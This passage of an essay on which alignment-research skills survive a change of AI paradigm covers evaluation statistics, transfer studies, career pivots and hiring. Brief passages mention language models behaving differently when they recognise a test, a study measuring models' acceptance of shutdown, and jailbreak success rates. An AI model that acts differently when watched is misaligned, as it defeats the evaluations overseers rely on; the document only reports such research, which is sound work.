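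That result is barely significant, and its significance depends on the method. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur about 6.5 percent of the time, just over the usual 5 percent limit. The usual interval relies on an approximation that works well only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which intervals that should have contained a model's true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time.

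The approximation is worst for scores near 0 or 100 percent, which are common in safety tests. If a model misbehaves in none of 20 trials, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, extends to a misbehavior rate of about 16 percent.

Treating related questions as independent is another common mistake. If the 200 questions were 40 problems in five wordings each, and a model always got all five wordings right or all five wrong, there would be only 40 independent results. The standard error of the difference in the first comparison would rise from 4.9 to about 11 points. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

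Software can do most of this arithmetic, but the user still has to tell it which questions are related. *evalci* (2026) describes a library that handles related questions, corrects for comparing many models at once, and estimates how many questions an experiment needs. By the standard formula, an experiment that gives each model different questions needs about 770 per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

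Many people therefore know the formulas, but perhaps few use them properly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites research showing that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If a standard error is half the correct size, a supposed 95 percent interval contains the true value only about 67 percent of the time.

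### Errors that statistics won't reveal

Even a correct interval accounts for only some of the ways a comparison can go wrong. Suppose 20 of the 200 shared questions, with their answers, were in the first model's training data, and it got all of them right from memory. On the other 180, it got 104 right, or 58 percent. If the second model scored 55 percent on those, most of the difference disappears. Adding more questions from the same source would narrow the interval without correcting this error. To correct it, someone has to at least suspect that the training data contained some of the test questions.

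The grader could also be wrong. If the second model tends to write its answers in an unusual format, and the grader rejects one in nine of its correct answers for that reason, the model's true score is about 62 percent and the two models are equally good. Kaplan argues that a grader's mistakes matter less when comparing the same model before and after a change, because consistent mistakes cancel out. They may not cancel out when comparing two models with different styles, or when the change affects something the grader can't recognize.

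A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Collecting more answers doesn't help, since they all come from the same artificial situation. This problem arises only with systems that can tell tests from real use, so a researcher used to earlier image classifiers might not think to check for it.

Kaplan's own experiment combines general rigor with this kind of local knowledge. Kaplan had developed a method to measure whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse, and the experiment used it to look for changes in a model's tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to check that the method found no difference. The next step was to train models on medical advice that contained known shares of subtly harmful advice, to see how large a change had to be for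 the test to detect it.

The behavior of Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, changed along with the share of harmful advice. Qwen3.5-9B does reason first, and its answers seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. They changed clearly only at 90 percent. But measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the share rose, and its answers also shifted steadily when Kaplan switched off the reasoning.

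Any careful experimenter would have wanted to explain why the two measurements disagreed. Finding the explanation was easier for someone who knew that switching off these models' reasoning was possible and might matter. Kaplan also checked whether the questions that looked most like tests gave different results. He found no sign that they did, but couldn't rule out that the models recognized the tests. The study covers only two small models, so it is better evidence for the method than for how reasoning models behave in general.

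### How working researchers combine method and local knowledge

Advice from experienced researchers usually mixes general principles with methods specific to one kind of AI system. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez, who works on language models, adopts the general rule of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible. He first tries an idea in a chat window with 10 to 100 messages, then adds examples to the prompt, then samples many answers and keeps the best. He fine-tunes a model only after that, and reinforcement learning is generally a last resort. Starting with the informative test that takes the least effort would suit any system, but the order of these steps depends on what is easy to do with language models.

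Someone comfortable with mathematics could easily derive some of his local knowledge. Perez warns that a single score from a reward model means little unless compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. This follows from the formula for preferences in RLHF, which contains only the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. He also warns against interpreting the raw probabilities of an RLHF-trained model, because without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a fully trained model would always give the same answer to a given prompt. In the formula for π*, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer as β approaches zero. A mathematically mature researcher could derive similar warnings for a new training method from its objective, before making the mistakes.

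Other advice comes only from experience. Perez recommends experiments of at most about 16 hours, so that researchers can run them overnight and plan the next in the morning. He and his colleagues found a regular pattern in how jailbreaks improve with more attempts only after they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate. Based on earlier work on how performance changes with model size, he suggests testing on at least 300 examples and considers 1,000 fairly safe. If each model got different questions, even 300 would be too few for the 7-point difference, since the interval would still include zero, but 1,000 would be enough. His minimum worked well for finding trends, but it would be a mistake to use it for every comparison.

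In a late-2022 essay for newcomers, another alignment researcher described losing several months to a project that used Bayesian neural networks, which are supposed to estimate how uncertain their predictions are. A colleague later found that many of the algorithms, including the one in the project, often failed on simple artificial problems. The researcher recommends trying such problems early. One reader warned that improvements on toy problems often disappear on real ones, and advised spending almost no time on toy problems when the idea is mainly empirical. Both can be right, because failure on an easy problem is good evidence that a tool doesn't work, while success is weak evidence that it will work on a hard one. Deciding which complications a toy problem can leave out still takes knowledge of the system.

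A course by MAIA, a student group at MIT, likewise teaches the stages of an empirical project and the design of fast experiments alongside current research agendas. The general skills may be fairly quick to learn. The writer who interviewed researchers about their skills heard that juniors often read too much into their results, but that many are suspicious enough from the start or become so after one round of peer review. The writer hesitated to call this a minor skill, because experiments tend to have more hidden problems than even a suspicious researcher expects.

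Researchers studying an unfamiliar system won't yet know which problems to expect. Measuring the same system twice without changing it, as Kaplan did, is a good way to begin because it doesn't require a theory of what might go wrong. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the measurement is at fault.

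## What do studies of experts and of scientists who changed fields show?

Psychologists have tested whether people who design good experiments on one subject can also do so on another. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) gave the same scientific question to specialists in the topic, researchers who worked on other topics, and undergraduates. This let them separate general skill at designing experiments from knowledge of the topic.

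### An experiment on designing experiments

Participants had to judge two theories of what causes the spacing effect, which is that people remember material better if they spread out their study sessions. According to the context theory, memories become attached to the surroundings in which people study. Spreading out the sessions attaches a memory to more varied surroundings, so the test surroundings are more likely to match some of them. According to the regularity theory, people forget material more slowly if they have encountered it at long intervals, because they are likely to need it again after another long interval.

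Participants used a computer program to set six variables, such as the number of study sessions, the time between them and the type of memory test, and then saw results generated by a mathematical model of memory. They could run as many experiments as they liked in 40 minutes.

Four participants were psychologists who specialized in memory. Six were social or developmental psychologists with similar publication records, but they had averaged 1.5 papers on memory, compared with the specialists' 20. The other 30 were Carnegie Mellon undergraduates, whom Schunn and Anderson divided into two groups by their scores on a mathematics test.

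Across ten general skills, the two groups of psychologists did equally well and far better than the undergraduates. All ten psychologists mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment, but only 64 percent of the stronger undergraduates and 6 percent of the others mentioned them while designing any experiment. The psychologists never chose weak or needlessly complicated comparisons, such as two study sessions against three, and they rarely mistook noise for a real effect. More than a third of the undergraduates defended at least one conclusion by opinion alone. Mathematics scores made little difference, so the gap probably came more from research training than from general ability.

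However, the social and developmental psychologists did no better than the undergraduates on three skills that required knowledge of memory research. For example, memory specialists know that many effects depend on the type of test. In the simulation, spacing had no effect when people completed the beginnings of words instead of recalling a list. Without this knowledge, the type of test looks irrelevant to the two theories, and most of the other psychologists had less reason to vary it.

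This affected the conclusions people reached. All four specialists worked out that the context theory was wrong, but far fewer of the other participants did. The social and developmental psychologists sensibly allowed for their ignorance by changing at most two variables at a time. The specialists ran fewer experiments, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.8, but made each more complex because they had a better idea of what to look for.

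An alignment researcher starting work on an unfamiliar kind of AI system is in much the same position as the social psychologists. They will probably make fair comparisons and allow for chance, but they may fail to vary the one thing that matters. In Kaplan's experiment on harmful medical advice, that was whether the model reasoned before answering.

The real task would also be harder in one way, because the program listed the six variables, while researchers studying a new system have to think of the variables themselves. Schunn and Anderson note that they didn't test how people develop research questions or propose theories, which are a large part of research taste. On the other hand, nobody is a specialist in a new paradigm when it begins. The social psychologists look weak next to people who had studied memory for years, but without those specialists, they would have been the best available.

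With only ten psychologists, the smaller differences mean little. One of the six non-specialists ran an experiment in which nearly everyone remembered almost everything or almost nothing, which makes it hard to compare conditions. None of the four specialists did. But if specialists made this mistake just as often, the chance of all four avoiding it would still be

(5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.48.

The gap between the psychologists and the undergraduates on general skills is much better established.

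### What graduate school changes

Many psychologists used to doubt that general skills of this kind exist. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike found that people who practiced estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape improved little on rectangles of another. Detterman (1993) argued that people rarely apply what they have learned to new situations.

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) questioned this view in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*. They tested new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, and retested 206 of them two years later. The questions covered scientific studies and everyday life. In one, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12 percent fall in crime, and the best objection is that crime fell by 18 percent in the two nearest cities of similar size. Another asks why baseball players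 who average .450 in the first two weeks of a season never keep it up, and the right answer is that their early results may be luck.

Psychology students improved the most on such questions and medical students also improved substantially, while law and chemistry students showed no reliable change. Verbal reasoning improved only slightly in all four groups, so getting better at tests in general doesn't explain the psychology students' gains. Lehman and colleagues also gave the test twice, six weeks apart, to other medical and law students and found no gain from practice.

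Their explanation is that students learn the rules their subject makes them use. Psychologists and doctors deal with uncertain causes and several factors that change together, while chemists in their first years mostly study causes that always produce the same effect. Law students, like psychology and medical students, did improve on problems about if-then rules, which fits this explanation because lawyers constantly reason about what is permitted under which conditions.

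A partial repeat at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), compared first-year with third-year students. On the statistical and methodological questions, first-years in the social branches of psychology averaged 41 percent and third-years 64 percent. In chemistry, first-years averaged 29 percent and third-years 34 percent. In the branches of psychology closer to natural science, first-years averaged 47 percent and third-years 36 percent, but with only 17 people this difference could easily be chance.

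Lehman and colleagues separated the branches of psychology only after noticing that psychologists as a whole had improved less than those at Michigan, so the difference between branches needs confirmation. They suspect that both branches teach the rules formally but that social psychologists get more practice applying them to everyday events. If so, a statistics course is a poor substitute for working with messy data.

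Research on a well-known puzzle also suggests that formal instruction isn't enough. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, about 20 percent of people solved this puzzle, but about 60 percent solved a version about needing permission to do something. In another, a whole course in logic didn't help people solve the puzzle, but brief instruction in reasoning about obligations did.

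That is a reason to be cautious about mathematical maturity, since someone who can find a gap in a proof may not find one in an argument about AI risk. But the puzzle is a narrow test, and one logic course is much less training than years of reading and writing proofs.

The Michigan results suggest that the kind of work alignment researchers do now affects which skills they will keep after a paradigm change. Someone who spends two years evaluating models has to allow for noisy answers and several possible causes, much as a psychology student does. Someone who spends those years speeding up an established training process may get less of this practice, even if the work is just as difficult. Nobody has compared such researchers directly.

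The comparison fails because the test presented ready-made problems, with the right answer among the choices. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, distinguishes students who don't realize that something they learned applies from those who realize it does but can't use it. A multiple-choice question helps with the first difficulty, whereas in research nobody points out that a control group might be missing. Earlier experiments on statistical training are somewhat reassuring, since they suggested that its benefits may persist when people answer questions entirely outside the setting where they learned.

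### How far away is a new paradigm?

Psychologists call it near transfer when people apply what they learned in one setting to a very similar one, as when a mechanic repairs a new car whose engine resembles older ones. Far transfer is between settings that seem to have little in common, as when a chess player applies a principle of chess strategy to politics.

Research on far transfer has reached different conclusions. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some researchers think evidence for transfer is very hard to find, while others see transfer everywhere. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) attribute much of the disagreement to researchers comparing different things. They describe nine ways transfer can vary, and think it is a mistake to look for a single measure of how much far transfer people achieve.

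Three of the nine concern what people transfer: the kind of skill, how it changes performance, and whether people must remember to use it without being told. The other six concern the setting and can be used to compare the Michigan test with a change of AI paradigm.

| Part of the setting | Psychology student taking the Michigan test | Alignment researcher after a paradigm change |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | From psychology to baseball or crime | From one kind of AI system to another |
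| Place | The university | Usually the same workplace |
| Time since learning | Short, as training continues | Short for anyone still doing research |
| Purpose | From research to a test | Still research |
| Other people | Works alone on the test | Probably many of the same colleagues |
| Form of the task | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended experiments, as before |

On most rows, the researcher's new situation is closer to the old one than the student's was. That is encouraging for skills such as experimental rigor, which the student applied to quite different material. But the subject may matter more than the other five rows combined, and the researcher has to remember the right skill without prompting. The table shows which findings are more relevant, but not how much transfer to expect.

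A large change of subject can matter, as an experiment described by Schunn and Anderson shows. Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) asked people how they would increase Soviet farm production. Soviet specialists and political scientists who specialized in other regions both spent time working out the nature of the problem. Chemists, much like undergraduates, instead listed many concrete solutions. Schunn and Anderson note that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them.

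Schraagen (1993) asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas approached the task as systematically as specialists in the senses, but specialists who rated the designs preferred those by fellow specialists. The other psychologists' designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons.

According to one traditional explanation of such results, described in the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000), people transfer learning between tasks to the extent that the tasks share specific facts and skills. But a general procedure may need local knowledge before anyone can use it, as Schunn and Anderson point out. "Investigate surprising results" is good advice in every science, but people are surprised only if they expected something else. Researchers who know little about a new AI system may see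 a remarkable result and take it for normal behavior. Listing what the old and new work have in common may therefore not be enough to predict what will survive a paradigm change.

Psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, while adaptive experts understand why the procedures work and so can change them when conditions change. The two may look equally good on familiar tasks.

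The distinction applies even to knowledge that seems tied to transformers. For example, only an adaptive user of the tuned lens could have predicted that it would work on Mamba. Two researchers with the same publications and years of experience may therefore lose very different amounts of their expertise when the systems change. An employer could look for adaptive expertise by asking candidates what would have to be true of a new system for their favorite method to work on it.

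### The pivot penalty

Studies of careers cover longer periods and real research. Scientists who move away from their earlier work tend to produce papers with less impact, which the team that first measured the effect called the pivot penalty. To measure how far a scientist had moved, the team compared the journals that a new paper cited with those that the scientist's papers had cited in the previous three years. If the lists N and P count how often each journal appears in the new paper and the previous ones, the size of the pivot is

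1 − (N · P) / (‖N‖ ‖P‖).

A pivot of 0 means the same mixture of journals, and a pivot of 1 means no journals in common. Suppose a researcher's previous papers cited one journal 8 times and another 6 times. A new paper ignores the first journal, cites the second 3 times, and cites a third 4 times. The pivot is then

1 − (6 × 3) / (10 × 5) = 0.64.

The team applied this to 37 million papers published from 1970 to 2020 by researchers with at least five publications. It counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. The further researchers had moved, the less likely they were to produce a hit. The team found the same pattern among inventors in 1.8 million patents.

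The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an independent review, praises the study's data and broad applicability. It also raises other possible explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences, and questions the use of journals instead of fields to classify citations. The study's team found that the penalty also appeared when they classified citations into 154 fields.

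Even a real penalty needn't mean that researchers have lost skill. They may also have lost their audience, because people in the new field don't know them. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) helps with this question. It followed applicants to doctoral programs at a large research university, some of whom had previously studied another discipline. Among those who enrolled, an average-sized change of discipline was associated with a 10.7 percent lower graduation hazard, the chance of graduating in a given period for someone who hasn't yet graduated. If 20 percent of the remaining students would normally graduate in a particular year, about 18 percent of those who had made such a change would.

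The study found no reliable evidence that these students compensated by publishing more influential work. New doctoral students have hardly any scientific audience to lose, so it seems unlikely that losing one explains the whole disadvantage of changing discipline. But the applicants who changed discipline also had slightly weaker academic records, and they all came to one university. Students at other institutions may have different reasons for changing and face different competition.

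These findings make it hard to believe that most of an alignment researcher's expertise transfers without loss. If only taste, rigor and a security mindset mattered, moving to a new topic should do little harm. The findings are much less useful for predicting what happens when a whole field has to move.

The main problem is that impact is measured relative to other papers. Five percent of the papers in each field and year are hits by definition. If a new paradigm made every AI researcher half as productive, there would still be as many hits per hundred papers as before. The pivot penalty therefore shows how newcomers do compared with established researchers. When a paradigm is new, hardly anyone is established in it, so a researcher could lose a lot of useful knowledge without falling behind anyone.

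The measure of distance has a similar problem. AI researchers who cited the same conferences and preprint servers before and after a paradigm change would seem to have made small pivots, even if they had to relearn almost everything. A researcher who applied the same method to biology might make a larger pivot by this measure while using much more of what they already knew.

### When scientists have less choice

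Scientists who change fields in ordinary times may differ from those who stay. Some move because they see an unusual opportunity, and others because their work is going badly. So events that push many scientists to move at once are better evidence about the effects of a paradigm change.

The COVID-19 pandemic was one such event. The team that studied pivots collected about 95,500 papers on the disease from 2020 and found the penalty there too. The topic's urgency and popularity didn't protect researchers whose earlier work was further from it. However, scientists could still choose to carry on with other work, and specialists in viruses and public health had a head start.

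*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports that scientists in the United States who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues had growing difficulty getting funding as relations between the two countries worsened, and many changed topics. Those who moved further from their earlier topics lost less funding but had lower citation impact.

This shows why the losses from moving need to be compared with the losses from staying. After a paradigm change, an alignment researcher who stays with transformers might keep writing well-regarded papers for years about systems that developers no longer build. Citations could make staying look like the better decision, even if the work did little to make current AI safer.

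*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) is the study closest to this question. It examines scientists during the rise of deep learning, when the whole field was changing. Most of them made a partial shift, and 25 to 50 percent of their work overlapped with their earlier work. This group produced the largest share of the field's impact-weighted output, but only because it was so large. Its output per author was below the field's average.

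The study doesn't claim that these scientists should have moved further, because those who moved furthest may have been the ones whose skills transferred best to deep learning. Suppose, for example, that half the researchers in a field would keep 80 percent of their productivity if they moved, the other half would keep only 30 percent, and anyone who stayed would keep 50 percent. If the first half move and the second half stay, the movers keep 80 percent and the stayers 50. But the stayers still chose correctly, since moving would have cut their productivity to 30 percent.

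Now suppose the old approach becomes worthless and everyone has to move. The field as a whole keeps

(80 + 30) / 2 = 55 percent.

Someone who studied only the volunteers would have predicted 80. The bias can also go the other way if the people who volunteer to move are mostly those whose work was already failing. Selection bias is the main reason to be careful with famous examples of researchers who switched successfully, including Chris Olah.

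The deep learning study also discusses why scientists might not move as far as they want to. Retraining takes time, a large change is risky for a career, and funders tend to favor extensions of existing work. Successful scientists and large, established teams adapted more slowly because their earlier lines of research were still producing results. Expertise that would work well in a new paradigm may therefore go unused for a while because the people who have it have good reasons to stay in the old one. Alignment teams with a well-known, well-funded research agenda could also be tempted to stay with it.

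### Does moving get easier with experience?

If general skill builds up over a career, changing topics should reduce experienced researchers' impact less, and there is some evidence that it does. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares periods in the same researcher's career. An increase of one standard deviation in specialization, a large but not unusual difference between researchers, was associated with 25.7 percent more impact. The advantage was smaller for researchers with longer careers, although specializing never became a disadvantage.

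*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* similarly reports that the most productive scientists changed topic less often than average in the first 12 years of their careers, and more often than average after that. A young alignment researcher might take this as a reason to learn one area well before moving to others.

But these are correlations, and causation could run the other way. The topic-switching study suggests that some scientists change topic early in their careers because they chose one too difficult to make progress in. Successful senior scientists may move easily because their students and collaborators know the new topic, whether or not their own skills transfer.

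That last possibility matters for a change of AI paradigm. A senior researcher who moves to an established topic can hire someone who already understands it. Just after a paradigm change, there may be nobody to hire, so the researcher has to depend more on what they can learn themselves. Becoming a professor with a large laboratory would then be less useful preparation than it appears from the career statistics.

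## Which part accounts for most of a researcher's value?

Organizations that employ alignment researchers seem to give two answers to this question. In interviews, their leaders praise a kind of judgment that ought to outlast today's AI systems. Yet they mostly want to hire researchers who can quickly run experiments on those systems.

### What organizations look for

In late 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It concluded that research taste is "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill" for technical researchers to cultivate. The report synthesizes impressions from the interviews, so it doesn't show how many interviewees would have put taste first.

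The same report found that organizations currently strongly prefer Iterators. The term comes from an earlier report by the same program, for which yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. They described three types of researcher. Iterators are strong experimenters who get results quickly and use them to choose the next experiment. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and often start new research agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators.

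In 2024, the safety teams of large AI companies, organizations with fewer than ten employees, and people who fund independent research wanted Iterators most. Organizations with 10 to 30 employees wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators, because they needed people to manage staff and projects. Few organizations wanted another Connector, and one interviewee said that many people with big ideas don't have very good ones. Most organizations would still have made an exception for a Connector with a strong record.

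The best evidence that specific knowledge matters is how long new Iterators need to train. People from outside AI safety can need six months or more, which yams and colleagues attribute to the depth of knowledge the work requires. Some jobs require even narrower knowledge. According to MATS, engineers who build safety research into a company's products have to improve one aspect of a model's behavior without making others worse, which nobody can learn to do outside the leading AI companies. The companies fill most of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the internal systems. In Becker's terms, part of this knowledge is specific to the firm, so it can lose its value even if the paradigm stays the same.

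But an organization that hires an Iterator gets more than knowledge of current systems. Almost all Iterators had already proved themselves in another field, often as fast and productive engineers. They spent years becoming good at that, compared with six months of training. Their ability to learn quickly from experiments could survive a paradigm change even if much of what they learned in those six months did not.

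Connectors are nearly impossible to hire from outside the field, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to do a lot of it. Their expertise is therefore specific to alignment, though much of it may not be specific to transformers. Yams and colleagues also found that Connectors are more likely than Iterators to get anchored to their early views, which could make it harder for them to notice when an old assumption doesn't hold for a new kind of system.

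Academic researchers valued Connectors more than companies and small organizations did. They especially wanted work that connects transformers to older ideas in AI, because they saw transformers as one of several paradigms worth studying. So the demand for transformer knowledge depends partly on who is hiring.

### Why counting vacancies is misleading

A reader of the 2024 report pointed out that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Most small organizations form around the ideas of one Connector, who already fills that role. The MATS team answered that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations. Another reader expected diminishing returns from adding people to the same line of research. One of the report's writers replied that many interviewees had asked for about 50 Iterators,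 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. These numbers describe how many people of each type an organization can use, not how much each person contributes. One person's taste can guide the work of fifty others, though each of them needs to know how to run the experiments.

Most technical organizations interviewed in 2025 expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years because they thought AI would take over more of the routine experimental work. In 2024, interviewees had disagreed about future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, someone from the MATS team said they hadn't formally checked but thought it was roughly right.

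Job advertisements provide a larger sample but less detail. One analysis covered 3,654 AI safety and security postings on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board labels each posting with the main skills it requires. Research was a label on 43 percent of postings, policy on 24 percent, software engineering on 21 percent and information security on 19 percent. In postings from AI companies, information security (49 percent) and software engineering (39 percent) were more common than research (37 percent).

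This count can't separate lasting expertise from expertise tied to the current paradigm, because the label "research" covers both good judgment and knowledge of transformers. It also omits jobs that organizations fill privately, which probably include many senior positions. Of the 349 leadership postings, only about 9 percent had the research label, while 52 percent had the management label. That difference may reflect which leadership jobs organizations advertise more than what a research leader needs to know.

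In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 leaders of organizations working to make advanced AI go well reported the most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship, except to do technical AI research. That exception agrees with the MATS reports' findings on Iterators.

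### Pay and scarcity

Few people in AI safety speak Mandarin, and the skill will be equally useful under any paradigm, but it won't improve an experiment. So the hardest skill to find isn't necessarily the one that produces the best research. Pay doesn't directly measure scarcity or research quality, because it depends on how much an employer gains from the work and whether somebody else could do it.

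According to MATS, a shortage of senior people who can supervise others is a major limit on the growth of technical organizations, because each can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers. One writer of the 2024 report estimated that a manager lets an organization add 5 to 10 Iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output. By that estimate, a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, provided the organization couldn't have hired the Iterators otherwise. Much of this value comes from the shortage, so if good managers became plentiful, each would be worth less to an employer, even with the same skills.

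The high pay of the best-known AI researchers doesn't settle whether exceptional talent accounts for most of their value. In *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Epoch AI roughly estimates that they earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues at leading companies, and possibly over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher in AI. But it argues that we should expect large gaps in pay even if the best researchers were only slightly better.

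The argument uses what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It occurs when a person's work can reach a very large market, as an improvement to ChatGPT reaches almost a billion users, and a larger number of less able people can't easily replace one better person. Suppose a company has the computing power for ten large experiments. A superstar chooses well enough to learn something from three, while a very good researcher learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all choose the same two. The third result could be worth a fortune, even though the superstar is only 1.5 times as good.

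Other reasons for top researchers' high pay have even less to do with talent. Companies that believe they are in a race may pay enormous sums for a small advantage. Many top researchers also manage teams, and some know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Those results are highly specific to current systems, so some of the pay that people attribute to brilliance may be for expertise that a paradigm change would make worthless.

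Pay is probably an even worse guide to the value of alignment research. If a researcher prevents an accident, most of the benefit goes to people who aren't paying the researcher's salary.

### How much better is the best taste?

A few forecasters have tried to estimate directly how much good judgment contributes to results. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) did so in *Takeoff Forecast* to predict how fast AI could improve once it helps with AI research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. The forecasters had guessed 4 times faster. The median answer from eight people was 6.25 times.

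They attribute a factor of 3.25 to experiment selection, which includes having ideas, setting priorities and interpreting results. If the factors multiply, that leaves

6.25 / 3.25 ≈ 1.9

for everything else, mainly writing the code for experiments, running them and monitoring them. On these figures, choosing experiments differs more between people than carrying them out.

Because no real company consists entirely of median researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that replacing a company's actual staff with people as good as its best would produce half of the speedup, measured in doublings. That is a factor of √6.25 = 2.5, with a wide range of 1.25 to 5.

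A newer forecasting model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), includes research taste as a separate quantity that multiplies the value of experiments. It assumes that someone at the 99.9th percentile of taste, or one researcher in a thousand, gets 3.7 times as much from experiments as the median researcher. It also assumes that each step of one standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. Since the 99.9th percentile is about 3.09 standard deviations above the median, each step is worth

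3.7^(1/3.09) ≈ 1.53.

A researcher at the 90th percentile would then have about 1.7 times the median taste. Differences of that size matter, but they are far smaller than the differences in pay.

These assumptions draw partly on a survey of 12 people, which the forecasters gave little weight. According to the model's description, many of its values are intuitive guesses. Its figure of 3.7 is close to the earlier 3.25, but the same forecasters worked on both, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. One outside researcher thought the model might undervalue the very best people, because it averages taste across a company, while those people can set the direction for everyone else.

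All these estimates are about making AI more capable, where a researcher soon finds out whether a new method improved the model. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for alignment research. The estimates are also opinions about how much taste matters, and tests of taste have found surprisingly little of it. Panels of experts, for example, did no better than chance at predicting which of two methods would work. The respondents may have credited their best colleagues with taste when some of the difference came from luck, a good project or more computing power.

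Some experimental evidence supports the other side. In Schunn and Anderson's study, psychologists who weren't memory specialists had general research skills as good as the specialists' but reached the right conclusion far less often.

### Why neither part has a share of its own

The forecasters' models multiply judgment by the ability to carry out experiments, and one can do the same with general skill (G) and specific knowledge (K):

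output = G × K.

A researcher who lacks either the judgment to choose worthwhile experiments or the skill to run them produces nothing of value. In a comment on the report by yams and colleagues, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the team's paper applying sparse autoencoders to one of the company's large models, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers.

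If a researcher's output is general skill multiplied by knowledge of current systems, asking what fraction of it comes from general skill makes no sense, just as it makes no sense to ask what fraction of a field's area comes from its length. For example, suppose the median researcher scores 1 on both factors, and a top researcher scores 3.7 for taste, as in the AI Futures model, and 2 for knowledge of current systems, which is an invented number. The top researcher then produces 7.4 times as much as the median researcher.

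Without the advantage in taste, this researcher would produce 2 instead of 7.4, a loss of 73 percent. Without the advantage in knowledge, they would produce 3.7, a loss of 50 percent. The losses add up to more than 100 percent because each advantage raises output more for a person who also has the other.

One can still ask which factor varies more between people. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the parts of the gap add up properly:

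log 7.4 = log 3.7 + log 2.

Taste then accounts for 65 percent of the gap and knowledge for 35 percent. The top researcher is 2.9 doublings ahead of the median, with 1.9 coming from taste and one from knowledge.

The answer depends heavily on which people one compares. Graduates of the same training program mostly know the same things, so the advantage in knowledge might be only a factor of 1.2, and taste would account for 88 percent of the gap. In a group that includes mathematicians who have never trained a network, the advantage in knowledge might be a factor of 20, and the same advantage in taste would account for only 30 percent.

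The same employers praise taste and hire for specific knowledge, possibly because they first turn away people who don't know enough to do the work. Among those who remain, knowledge varies less, so differences in taste matter more. Taste is also harder to judge from an application. MATS reports that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Employers have too few supervisors to risk a hiring mistake, so they rely mainly on their own experience working with a candidate or on the word of colleagues they trust.

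The 65 percent figure also depends on counting taste entirely in the general part. The comment *Research is exploration* argues that taste comes from experience of experiments and is not a generic capacity. Suppose that half of the top researcher's advantage in taste, measured in doublings, comes from familiarity with current systems. That half is a factor of √3.7 ≈ 1.9 and counts as specific knowledge. The general part then accounts for 33 percent of the gap and the specific part for 67 percent, which reverses the answer although the researcher is the same. Much of the disagreement over which part matters most may be about how to classify taste.

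There may also be more than two factors. Epoch AI notes that if many skills multiply, a few people will end up far ahead of the rest. A researcher who is 1.5 times as good as the median at each of five skills would produce 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as much without being extraordinary at any of them, so no single skill would explain their success.

The formula fits teams less well than individuals, because colleagues can supply what a person lacks. A senior researcher who has never used the latest tools can still choose a good experiment for a colleague who has. But after a paradigm change, the whole team may lack the specific knowledge, in which case K is low for everyone.

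### What would a paradigm change cost?

For planning, an estimate of how much work a researcher would lose is more useful. Suppose a paradigm change cuts someone's output by 70 percent by making most of their specific knowledge useless, and their output recovers at a steady rate over one year. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The loss over that year would average half of 70 percent, so the researcher would lose 35 percent of the work they would otherwise have done in the first year, or 7 percent of the work they would have done in the first five years.

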